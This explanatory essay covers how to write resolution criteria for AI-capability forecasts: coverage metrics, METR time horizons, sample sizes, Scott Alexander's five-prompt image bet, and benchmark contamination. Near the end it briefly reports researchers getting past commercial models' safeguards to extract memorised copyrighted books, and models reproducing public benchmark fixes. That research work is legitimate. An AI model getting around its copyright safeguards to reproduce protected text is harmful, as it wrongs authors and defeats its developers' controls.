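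A writer can avoid the confusion by stating both quantities. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which a system's chance of success is at least τ. At τ = 90%, the erratic system scores 0% and the specialised one 50%. Criteria based on this measure might require that "on at least 60% of the prompts, at least nine of ten attempts succeed". The paper also shows that best-of-k coverage is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with more weight on low values as k grows. With unlimited attempts, a task counts as covered if the system has any chance of succeeding on it.

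### Counting attempts

Best of k comes from research on programs that write code, where it is usually called pass@k. A program can run each piece of code and check whether it works, so ten attempts with one success can be almost as useful as a single attempt that succeeds. With ten attempts at a two-hour film, somebody may have to watch up to 20 hours to find the good one, and a paying customer may reasonably say that the system failed nine times. A best-of-k rule therefore describes usefulness well only when checking takes little effort. *When More Sampling Hurts* points out that coverage requires a correct answer among the samples but doesn't require anyone to know which one it is.

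The criteria must also define an attempt. Another paper with the same main title, *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), stresses that the formula assumes independent attempts at one prompt. "Success in one of ten outputs" is ambiguous because it could also describe ten different prompts with one output each, which the formula doesn't cover. Attempts also aren't independent if a user reads each bad result and rewrites the prompt, because she is helping the system, and the tenth prompt may be a rather different request.

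Nobody knows p exactly, so a tester has to estimate coverage from a limited number of attempts. Suppose she runs one prompt 20 times, gets three good outputs and wants the best-of-five figure. Entering 3/20 as p gives 56%, but this method comes out slightly too low on average. The usual estimator instead counts what share of all possible groups of five outputs contains at least one good output:

1 − C(17, 5)/C(20, 5) = 1 − 6,188/15,504 ≈ 60%,

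where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) interprets the estimate in the same way, as the chance that a random group of k runs includes a success. A four-point difference would rarely matter, but it could in a market with a threshold of 58%.

A large k can also make a question a poor measure of progress. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that this can raise the success rate on a single attempt while lowering the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Users would then notice that the new model was better, but a market with a best-of-256 rule should move towards NO.

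### How far the threshold moves the answer

METR's time horizons show the effect of changing only the required success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced them, defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which this curve crosses 50% and 80%, so both come from the same runs.

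On METR's original task suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest METR had measured. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, which was about the same as older models', according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A question on whether Opus 4.5 could do most one-hour software tasks would resolve YES if "most" meant an expected success rate of 50%, and NO if it meant 80%.

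| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | about 4 h | about 4 |

The 80% figure for GPT-5 comes from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. The one for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, comes from the investor and writer Ramez Naam. The ratio for Mythos Preview is especially uncertain because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The rows are not strictly comparable, because METR enlarged its task suite and corrected a statistical mistake in early 2026, but in every row the choice of threshold changes the result by a factor of at least four or so.

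This gap also affects when a question resolves. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at seven months, possibly falling to four months in 2024. A factor of 10.7 is about 3.4 doublings, so if the 80% horizon grows at the same rate, a question that requires 80% will resolve between 14 and 24 months later than one that requires 50%. That delay could easily turn a likely YES into a likely NO for a market with a deadline two years away.

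Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, objects to the 50% standard itself. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the alarm over the Mythos Preview result, he argues that a graph that requires only 50% success does not address reliable performance. This is a strong argument against lenient criteria in general. Someone who makes five requests to a system that succeeds on 50% of prompts has a 3% chance of getting five good results. If a market had resolved YES for that system on "good output for most prompts", she would probably think the resolution did not match her experience.

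METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. For Opus 4.5, extending a logistic curve on a logarithmic time scale through the published 50% and 80% horizons puts the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. That isn't a reliable estimate, but it gives an idea of how short the tasks would have to be. METR also expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. Marcus could reply that someone who depends on a system today needs to know its current horizon at higher reliability, which a similar trend doesn't provide.

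Very strict thresholds are also sensitive to faults in the test. If one task in 50 is broken, a perfect system scores 98% and fails a 99% threshold. Questions about the whole economy have a similar problem. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, considers the date when AI could do 100% of jobs about as well as the median employee. The date may be very different for 99.999% of jobs, because a few odd occupations, such as underwater basket weaving, could be surprisingly hard to automate for uninteresting reasons. The 99.999% version allows for ten exceptions in a million jobs. Forecasters on the 100% version have to spend their time on those ten, and the market price will reveal little about the other 999,990.

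The guide calls this a failure of parameter tuning and recommends choosing the value at which the outcome is most uncertain. That is good advice for making a market informative, but it doesn't settle which ability people care about. A threshold of 55% might produce a price close to 50% and still be useless to a school that needs a system to work 95% of the time. It seems better to choose a success rate that would be high enough for the intended use, then adjust the deadline until the outcome is uncertain. For a product that ordinary people use without checking every result, 80% or 90% on the first attempt is a more natural meaning of "works for most prompts" than 51%. A lower threshold makes more sense for an early warning that a capability, such as breaking into computer networks, has become possible at all.

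### Who chooses the prompts

A percentage means little until the criteria define the population of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, reports that the company's coding agents, working on their own on internal research tasks, succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Suppose a question covers only these three kinds of work and divides the tasks that aren't monitoring equally between the other two. The same agents would then succeed on most tasks if monitoring makes up more than about 41% of the total, and on a minority if it makes up less.

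Question writers can sample prompts from what users actually ask. This measures usefulness, but common requests dominate the result. If half of all users want a birthday card with a cat on it, a system can achieve high coverage by handling that request well. Users also learn what a system can't do and stop asking for it, so coverage can rise without any improvement in the system. Usually only the company that runs the system has the records, so outsiders can't draw the sample.

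Sceptics instead look for prompts that expose a weakness, such as an object in an unusual position or a story that depends on who knows what. Such prompts help show whether a system understands an instruction or only copes with familiar ones, but the failure rate on them doesn't show how often the system fails for ordinary users. If a sceptic is allowed to add prompts after seeing the system, she can push coverage as low as she likes.

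The author can instead list the prompts in the criteria. Everyone then knows what they are betting on, and the tester can run the whole list instead of a sample. The 2022 bet on image generators listed only five. But the result applies only to the listed prompts, and developers can prepare for them unless the author keeps some secret until the test.

Two tests from late 2026 suggest how much can depend on this choice. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR has added more open-ended tasks to its tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results. One task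 was to design a new evaluation of AI systems. METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). On a question about most AI research tasks, a writer who includes only work that a program can check will get much higher coverage than one who also includes this kind of work.

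Naam makes the most ambitious version of this argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. On METR's chart, Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours. Naam puts the corresponding figure for real work at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. These horizons are about 27 and 15 times shorter than METR's. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and METR times people who are new to a project, whereas a company's own staff would often be faster. But a large gap is not surprising, since METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The gap is also larger than the one between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons.

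### How many prompts to test

If the question's author doesn't list every prompt that counts, the tester has to draw a sample, and a small sample can easily give the wrong answer. Suppose the criteria require success on more than half of the prompts. With a small sample, a system that would succeed on only 45% of all the prompts could pass, or one that would succeed on 55% could fail.

| Prompts in the test | Chance that the 45% system passes | Chance that the 55% system fails |
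|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 41% |
| 200 | 7% | 9% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The two columns differ because a tie counts as a failure. With 20 prompts, either system gets exactly ten right about 16% of the time. If the author writes "at least half" instead of "more than half", the 45% system's chance of passing rises from 25% to 41%.

Anyone who can repeat the test can exploit this. If ten people each test the 45% system on 20 fresh prompts, the chance that at least one of them reports a majority is 94%. Criteria that resolve YES as soon as "a test shows" success on most prompts are therefore very likely to resolve wrongly if the test is repeated this often. The author should specify which test counts, or require testers to pool all their results.

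A test with 1,000 prompts is practical when a chatbot answers in a sentence and a program can grade the answers. At $100 a film, 1,000 films would cost $100,000, and watching them would take about 2,000 hours. An author who can test only 20 can at least set the threshold well above 45%. If the criteria require 14 successes out of 20, the 45% system passes only 2% of the time and a system with 80% coverage passes 91% of the time. Systems between those levels could still pass or fail by chance, and forecasters should know that when they trade.

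METR has the same difficulty with long tasks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works there, predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Only weeks later, Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and the model had solved most of them. METR (2026) had already expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, including an increase from 14 to 31 in tasks lasting at least eight hours. A question on whether Opus 4.6 had reached ten hours would resolve YES on the published estimate, but the data were also compatible with a horizon of six hours. Since the resolver will use the published figure, a trader needs to forecast METR's sampling error as well as the model's ability.

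### Separate answers and example prompts

Some question writers have avoided a single threshold. Manifold's market on which movie prompts an AI will be able to follow in 2030 lists each prompt as a separate answer, so nobody has to define "most". In December 2025, prices ranged from 22% for a film about the life of one of the site's users to 59% for a prompt of more than 100,000 words. Alexander's crossover was at 47% and a film about a wooden icosahedron was at 48%.

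The average price of the 13 answers was about 49%, which estimates the share of these prompts that will succeed. Traders may have expected about half the prompts to work, or they may have thought there was a 49% chance that AI would be able to make films at all, and that such an AI would then manage nearly every prompt. The second seems more plausible here, because 12 of the 13 prices lay between 47% and 59%. To distinguish the two, the creator could add an answer such as "at least ten of these prompts succeed".

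Only 16 people had traded, and the prices weren't fully consistent. Any prompt of more than 100,000 words also has more than 10,000, but the answer for more than 100,000 words was at 59% and the one for more than 10,000 was at 55%. The creator had said that success on a very long prompt could settle the answers about shorter ones. More trading would probably remove the discrepancy, but traders have to divide their attention when a question has many answers.

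Each answer still needs rules about attempts. The creator planned to choose the most suitable model for each prompt, and saw no reason not to try every leading model until one succeeded, if that was affordable. If three models each had an independent 40% chance on a prompt, at least one would succeed 78% of the time. The answers therefore measure what the leading models can do together, which may be more than any one of them can do alone. If a system offered several scripts, however, the creator would choose one at random rather than let a person pick the best.

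Testing also costs money. When a trader asked whether the creator would pay $100 for every answer, the creator realised that 100 answers would cost $10,000, said the limit would drop to about $50 per film, and promised to spend up to $5,000. The creator also decided not to bet on the market, to avoid a conflict of interest. Few people who write play-money questions would spend that much, and those who won't pay for tests should choose a rule that other people's published results can satisfy.

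Manifold's *When will AI write great tailor-made math textbooks?* keeps a single answer but replaces the percentage with the word "reliably" and two example prompts. The AI must reliably produce a high-quality textbook on a subject the user chooses, suited to what the user already knows. One prompt is for a full proof of MIP* = RE, a result that connects computation with quantum physics, written for a reader who knows some complexity theory but no quantum mechanics. The other is for an advanced textbook on model theory, a branch of logic, with applications in analysis.

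These examples define the population of prompts better than "most prompts" could. They show that the author has specialised, graduate-level subjects in mind, and that the AI must adapt to a particular reader. The criteria also use David Cox's *Primes of the Form x² + ny²* as the standard of quality, set limits of $1,000 and one week, and allow the AI to ask simple questions about what the user wants. Under these criteria, an expert should find few or no major errors.

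"Reliably" still has no numerical threshold. If a resolver tested only the two examples, a system with a 70% chance on each would pass both 49% of the time. The examples work better as a guide for choosing perhaps 20 new prompts of the same kind. Checking 20 advanced textbooks for errors would take experts months, though, and the author instead plans to follow the community's consensus. In April 2026, only two people had traded on the market, and they gave 2032–2033 the same 23% chance as 2036 or later, including never.

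## The five-prompt image bet, 2022 to 2025

Testing whether a model can handle a set of prompts can be quick when the outputs are pictures, which take seconds to make and check. In June 2022, Scott Alexander bet $100 on such a test with Vitor, a commenter on his blog. The terms specified the prompts, the number of attempts and the pass mark. That is more detail than most questions about AI give, but people still disagreed about whether particular systems had met the terms.

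### The claim and the terms

The argument began with DALL-E 2, an image generator OpenAI had just released. It drew individual objects well but was bad at compositionality, which here means combining objects, properties and positions as the prompt requires. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath, it mostly drew the right shapes and colours in the wrong arrangement.

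Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most of these mistakes. In a reply reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Vitor called them "the very heart of the issue", saying that understanding such prompts required an internal model of the world. He thought truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", or about as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence.

They agreed to test the best image generator available on June 1, 2025, with Alexander choosing which one that was. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the full terms. The five prompts asked for:

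- a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library, who has a raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth
- an oil painting, set in a factory, of a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat
- digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- a farmer with a red basketball in hand, standing in a cathedral and drawn as pixel art

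The system would make ten images for each prompt. A prompt passed if the scene was correct "in every particular" in at least one of the ten, and Alexander won if three of the five prompts passed. If he and Vitor disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would decide.

These terms are strict about each image, which fails if a single bell is misplaced, but lenient about everything else. Alexander can win even if 47 of the 50 images are wrong. Vitor's claim was about truly solving compositionality, but he accepted a test that a system could pass without coming close to solving it.

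The table shows the main gradings. Several come from Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI systems. The company reported the stake as $3,000 in its article, but Alexander put it at $100 in his own account.

| System and grader | Raven | Cat | Llama | Fox | Farmer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, June 2022, Alexander | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Imagen, September 2022, Alexander | – | pass | pass | – | pass | 3 |
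| Imagen, September 2022, Surge AI | – | pass | – | – | – | 1 |
| DALL-E 3, January 2024, Surge AI | – | pass | – | – | pass | 2 |
| Imagen 3, late 2024, a blogger | – | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 |
| Imagen 3, late 2024, Alexander | – | pass | pass | – | pass | 3 |
| GPT-4o, June 2025, Alexander and Gwern | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 5 |

The cat prompt passed in every grading after the first, while the raven prompt failed until the last. Alexander could have claimed a fairly safe win in 2022 if all five prompts had been as easy as the cat, but he would have needed GPT-4o if they had all been as hard as the raven.

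### Imagen and the early victory claim

Three months after making the bet, Alexander announced that he had won it. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he judged that Google's Imagen had got the cat, llama and basketball prompts right. By his count, PARTI, another Google model, got two prompts right within the ten images the terms allowed and a third on its eleventh.

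Google did not let Imagen depict people, so Alexander replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. This made the farmer harder to judge. He accepted a robot in a little hat, arguing that Imagen would have drawn a farmer just as well if he had been able to ask for one. That may be true, but the prompt he tested was not the one in the bet. Alexander later wrote that he and Vitor had agreed on the robots, but Vitor says they never did.

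Commenters objected to Alexander's count, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI asked the company's raters to look at the images. First, some raters saw an image without its prompt and tried to guess the prompt. In the published guesses, nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox. Raters mistook the raven's key for a cane or an umbrella. One rater described the llama's bell as being around its neck, and another said it was hanging from its snout. Nobody recognised the robot with the basketball as a farmer or noticed a cathedral, and the ball looked more orange than red.

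Ten raters then saw each image with its prompt and judged whether the image was accurate. Nine accepted one of the cat pictures, and seven accepted each of two others. The raters split five to five on the best llama picture. Some of those who rejected it saw a globe instead of a bell, and others weren't sure the bell was attached to the llama. The images for the other prompts clearly failed, so Surge AI concluded that only the cat prompt had met the terms.

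The two methods can give different results for the same prompt. People guessing the cat prompt placed the scene on a stage or against a striped pastel background, and nobody mentioned a factory. A grader who knows that a picture should contain a factory or a bell can find one in a vague shape. But a viewer describing a picture may leave out something plainly there, so blind guessing could fail a good image. The bet's terms didn't specify either method.

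They also had no rule for a split vote, since they named only one judge. If half the raters had been enough, the llama would have passed and Imagen would have scored two, still short of three. Alexander withdrew his claim. According to his retraction, which Scene Wiki's *Edwin Chen* reproduces, most raters thought one or two images matched their prompts, rather than three.

Even the accepted prompt was ambiguous, because "looking at a cat wearing a top hat" could mean that the man is wearing the hat. When 20 raters compared Imagen's robots and cats with DALL-E 2's, one rater preferred Imagen if the hat belonged on the cat and DALL-E 2 if it belonged on the robot. Most people read the prompt as Alexander did, but he could have removed the ambiguity by writing "a cat that is wearing a top hat".

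The terms called for a test on June 1, 2025, so strictly no result from 2022 could settle the bet. Alexander treated it as a bet on whether any system would succeed *by* that date, which would have let him test each new system until one produced a lucky set of images.

### DALL-E 3 and the 90% forecast

In December 2022, Metaculus posted *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), which set an earlier deadline than the bet and named a judge by adding the condition "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The community forecast was 90%, with a range of 86% to 91%, and 85 people took part. Alexander quotes 62% from prediction markets.

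Chen published the verdict in January 2024 in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. Five raters judged ten images per prompt from each system. None of Midjourney's 50 images passed. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine images and the farmer in two, but failed every attempt at the other three prompts. Metaculus resolved the question as No.

DALL-E 3 also nearly failed the farmer prompt because of the shade of red. Surge AI found most of the basketballs more orange than red, and thought even the two acceptable ones could have been redder. DALL-E 3 just missed on the fox prompt. In one image the fox wore red lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut, who wasn't holding it. In another the astronaut held the fox with both hands, but the lipstick was unconvincing. Chen had people describe both pictures without seeing the prompt. One thought a cherry was coming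 out of the second fox's mouth, and another saw a tongue.

Each picture had the detail the other lacked, but the terms required one picture with every detail. If Chen had accepted either, DALL-E 3 would have reached three prompts and the Metaculus question would have resolved YES.

The 90% forecast therefore looks better as a forecast about the technology than the outcome suggests, but it was probably too high as a forecast of Chen's ruling, because Surge AI's evaluation of Imagen had already shown how closely its raters looked at such details. One NO doesn't prove it was too high, since events with a 10% chance do happen. A forecaster who held 90% for the whole year scored as badly as they would have if DALL-E 3 had failed every prompt.

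### GPT-4o and the final ruling

In late 2024, a blogger tried the prompts on Imagen 3 and counted four passes. Alexander, apparently looking at the same images, counted three, because he saw no lipstick on the fox. Either count would have won the bet if Chen, the judge, had agreed and the terms had allowed an early result. Alexander tried to reach Chen for a ruling, got no answer and waited for the deadline.

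On June 1, 2025, a reader ran the prompts on GPT-4o, and Alexander counted all five as correct on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won". Gwern was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, and people allow for the lighting when they judge an object's colour.

The ruling on the ball didn't affect the outcome, since Alexander needed only three prompts. Some commenters on Astral Codex Ten still had doubts about the ball and other pictures. One pointed out that the dark lines in the stained glass often didn't join up the way the metal strips between real panes do, and that the fox had no proper snout. Another saw nothing that identified the cat's surroundings as a factory, and a third called the ball obviously orange.

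Someone who accepted all four objections would have given GPT-4o one pass, the same score Surge AI gave Imagen in 2022. That would be harsh, since the reader who doubted the factory agreed that Alexander had won, and the one who criticised the glass thought 4/5 a fairer score. But "in every particular" doesn't distinguish between a missing key and badly drawn lead in the stained glass, so Gwern had to decide how much detail mattered.

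A more exact rule for the colour would also have been hard to write. When readers argued about the ball in another of Alexander's images, one measured its pixels and found a red-to-green ratio of about 5, against 2.5 on a fox's orange fur. A threshold between those numbers would give every judge the same answer, but it could reject a ball that looks red to people because they allow for a yellow tint. Gwern accepted this one for that reason.

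Vitor conceded, but complained that Alexander had announced a victory in 2022 without asking him. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander apologised for this and for slightly changing the terms without consulting Vitor. Vitor also argued that he had been too pessimistic "but not by a lot", and that he would have won a two-year bet. The gradings support this last claim, since Surge AI's latest result in June 2024 was two out of five, for DALL-E 3, and Imagen 3 did not reach Alexander's count of three until late that year.

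### How much the ten attempts helped

Soon after agreeing to the terms, Vitor had written in a comment on Marcus's blog that taking only the best sample made the task too easy for the AI, though he wouldn't try to pull out of the bet over it.

Suppose each image has an independent 10% chance of being correct. All ten attempts at a prompt fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, so the prompt passes with probability 0.651. The chance that at least three of the five prompts pass is

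10 × 0.651³ × 0.349² + 5 × 0.651⁴ × 0.349 + 0.651⁵ ≈ 77%.

With one image for each prompt, the same system would win less than 1% of the time.

| Chance that an image is correct | Alexander wins with ten images per prompt | Alexander wins with one image per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 94% |

With ten images, a system needs a success rate of only about 6.7% to give Alexander an even chance, compared with 50% with one image. At 6.7%, a user would throw away about 14 of every 15 pictures.

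The calculation assumes that all the prompts are equally hard, which the gradings contradict. DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 images right, or 22%. With a 22% chance for every image, Alexander would have won more than 99% of the time. He didn't win with DALL-E 3 because nine of the 11 correct images were for the cat prompt. With one image per prompt, DALL-E 3 would have passed 1.1 prompts on average (0.9 for the cat and 0.2 for the farmer), and ten images raised that to two. The extra attempts helped, but they could do little for prompts that the system almost never got right.

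Alexander's best answer to Vitor's complaint is that GPT-4o got every prompt right on its first attempt, so the extra attempts didn't decide the final result and it would have won under a much stricter rule. He also came to think that the judges had been right to reject the earlier systems, which sometimes produced a correct image by coincidence. But five successes can't establish how reliable GPT-4o was. A system with a 55% chance of getting each image right would get all five about 5% of the time, so the result is good evidence against a success rate of 10% or 20%, but much weaker evidence for one of 90%.

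### Public prompts and harder prompts

The five prompts had been public for three years when GPT-4o generated images from them. OpenAI could in principle have trained the model on the prompts, or the model could have learned something from the many online discussions of what the pictures should contain. Gary Marcus raised this objection after Alexander declared victory.

Alexander replied that GPT-4o did about as well on new prompts of similar difficulty. One reader had suggested a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, and was satisfied with the picture. This makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation, but these were informal later trials with no agreed number of prompts or attempts.

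Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten proposed a better arrangement for future bets. The two sides would agree on ten prompts in private, and a computer would pick five at random to publish. Everyone could use those five to follow progress, while Gwern kept the other five secret and used them to settle the bet. For a bet over 50 pictures, this would have taken very little extra work. Developers could not have prepared a system for the held-out prompts, and the random choice would have stopped either side from making them easier or harder than the public ones.

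Held-out prompts would still test only one level of difficulty. Alexander also asked GPT-4o for a picture of a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a headline about his bet, while a raven on its shoulder held a key in its mouth. In the picture he published, the raven was almost an arm's length from the fox's neck.

Longer prompts are harder partly because there are more details to get wrong. If a system gets each detail right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets five details right in 77% of images, ten in 60% and fifty in 8%. Real mistakes probably aren't independent, and the bet would have allowed nine more attempts. One reader said that Flux, another image generator, drew the long prompt perfectly on the first try, while another found that Flux failed nearly all of the five original prompts.

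In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus congratulated Alexander on winning but argued that success on some prompts does not imply mastery of composition. This is a fair criticism of how Alexander presented the result. His post said the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality", but the terms required only three acceptable pictures.

In 2022, Marcus had proposed a more demanding kind of evidence in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, citing a benchmark of compositionality by Thrush and colleagues on which people scored 90% and no model did much better than chance. The bet lacked a natural standard for "mastery", which a human score provides. Vitor had never expected the bet to settle the matter scientifically. He thought that even a sloppy bet helped people state their intuitions in a form that could turn out false, and made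 it harder to change the criteria afterwards.

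## Ruling out copies of existing works

A search engine for existing pictures would have done badly on the five prompts in Alexander's bet. Presumably no artist had ever made pixel art of a farmer with a red basketball in a cathedral, for example. A question that requires "good output for most prompts" may not rule out copying. If a tester asks for a detective novel, a system can return one that a person wrote decades ago, and the output will count as good even though the system wrote nothing.

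### A library that passes the test

Suppose a system can't write but stores 100,000 published novels and returns whichever best fits the prompt. Of the test prompts, 60% are broad requests that some stored novel fits, such as "a detective novel set in London". The other 40% combine unusual demands, such as a comic novel in letters about a lighthouse keeper in Mongolia. The system succeeds on all the broad prompts and almost none of the others, so its coverage is just over 60%.

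If "most" means more than half, the library would pass about 76% of the time with a sample of 20 prompts and more than 99% of the time with 200. It fails if the criteria require 90%.

Requiring repeated successes doesn't rule out copies, because the library returns the same book every time. The library would satisfy even a rule of nine successes in ten attempts on at least 60% of the prompts.

The 90% threshold excludes the library only because so many of the prompts are unusual. If the author samples prompts from real users and 95% of them are broad, the library passes that threshold too. The number of demands in each prompt is a better defence. Suppose each demand rules out 19 of every 20 novels, whatever the other demands are. A given novel then fits a prompt with m demands with probability 1/20^m, and the chance that at least one of N stored novels fits is

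1 − (1 − 1/20^m)^N.

| Demands in the prompt | Chance that one of 100 novels fits | Chance that one of 100,000 novels fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 22% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 46% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 3% |

The library would have to be 20 times larger to make up for one extra demand. Real demands aren't independent, though. Many novels with a detective also have a murder, so asking for both hardly narrows the choice, while lighthouses and Mongolia rarely appear together.

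Many current AI systems can search the web, though no company is likely to present a search engine alone as a system that writes novels. Most traders who discussed pipelines on Alexander's movie market were willing to accept them, and a pipeline could include a library of existing works. The model itself may also have memorized some works.

### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Language models can reproduce passages from some of their training texts verbatim or nearly so, even though they don't store the texts as files. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this memorisation for 200 books and 14 models whose trained parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training.

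The researchers gave each model 50 tokens of a book, or roughly 38 words, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this throughout the book. Even a low probability is a sign of memorisation, because a model that assigned 90% to each correct token would have only a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right. The researchers therefore counted a passage as recoverable if its probability was at least 0.1%, and calculated what share of the book's text lay in such passages.

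Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 were recoverable even from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised the most. But the same model had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which Cooper and colleagues describe as an extreme case. Prompted with the book's first few words, it regenerated the whole novel almost perfectly, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta, was recoverable.

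The share depends heavily on the required probability. For *Harry Potter*, it falls from 96% to 91% if each passage must have a probability of at least 1%, to 75% at 10%, and to 43% at 50%.

Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text, but these don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book nearly word for word and came in the right order. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*.

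Most of their attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. The settings differed from model to model, so the figures can't be used to rank the four, and all four now have successors that may behave differently. A small percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% recovered from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, the length of a short story.

Both teams also tried books from 2025, which were too new to be in the models' training data. Cooper and colleagues could recover only copyright notices and popular quotations, and Ahmed and colleagues failed with all four models. This is strong evidence that the long matches came from memory rather than good guessing.

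These two studies show that some models contain whole books, but not that an ordinary request would produce one. In both, the researchers chose a book, supplied its opening and tried to make the model continue it. With two of the four commercial models, they also had to get past safeguards. Neither team tested whether someone who asks for "a novel about a boy who discovers he is a wizard" would receive J. K. Rowling's.

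Memorisation alone is therefore a fairly small threat to a question about ordinary prompts. The books that models memorise most completely are often popular ones, which a judge is likely to recognise. There also seem to be few such books, so the table's column for 100 novels is probably a better guide than the one for 100,000. The threat is larger if the criteria allow any prompting method, because a trader who wants a YES can then look for a prompt that produces a memorised text.

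### Tests whose answers are public

Benchmarks have the same problem, called test contamination, when a model's training data include the tasks or their solutions. The model can then do well partly by remembering them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task is a real bug report, and the human programmer's fix is public.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had tested its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the human programmer's fix or specific details of the task's text.

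GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, and OpenAI concluded that the model had information from the release notes. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by six percentage points in the previous six months. Memorizing 31 answers would be enough to produce a rise of that size, but nobody has shown that GPT-5.2 memorized all 31, so the comparison doesn't prove that memorization caused the rise.

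Many of the tasks were also faulty. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and 82 of them (59.4%) had serious defects. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others checked for functions that the description never mentioned. A system that had not seen the answers would score about 84% if it failed all 82 and solved every other task. This is only a rough ceiling, since some of the 82 may be extremely difficult but not impossible. But if a forecasting question required a score of 90%, a system that had seen the answers would have a large advantage over one that was just very good at programming.

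Switching to another benchmark can introduce new faults. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The company also favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, though it admits this takes a lot of resources.

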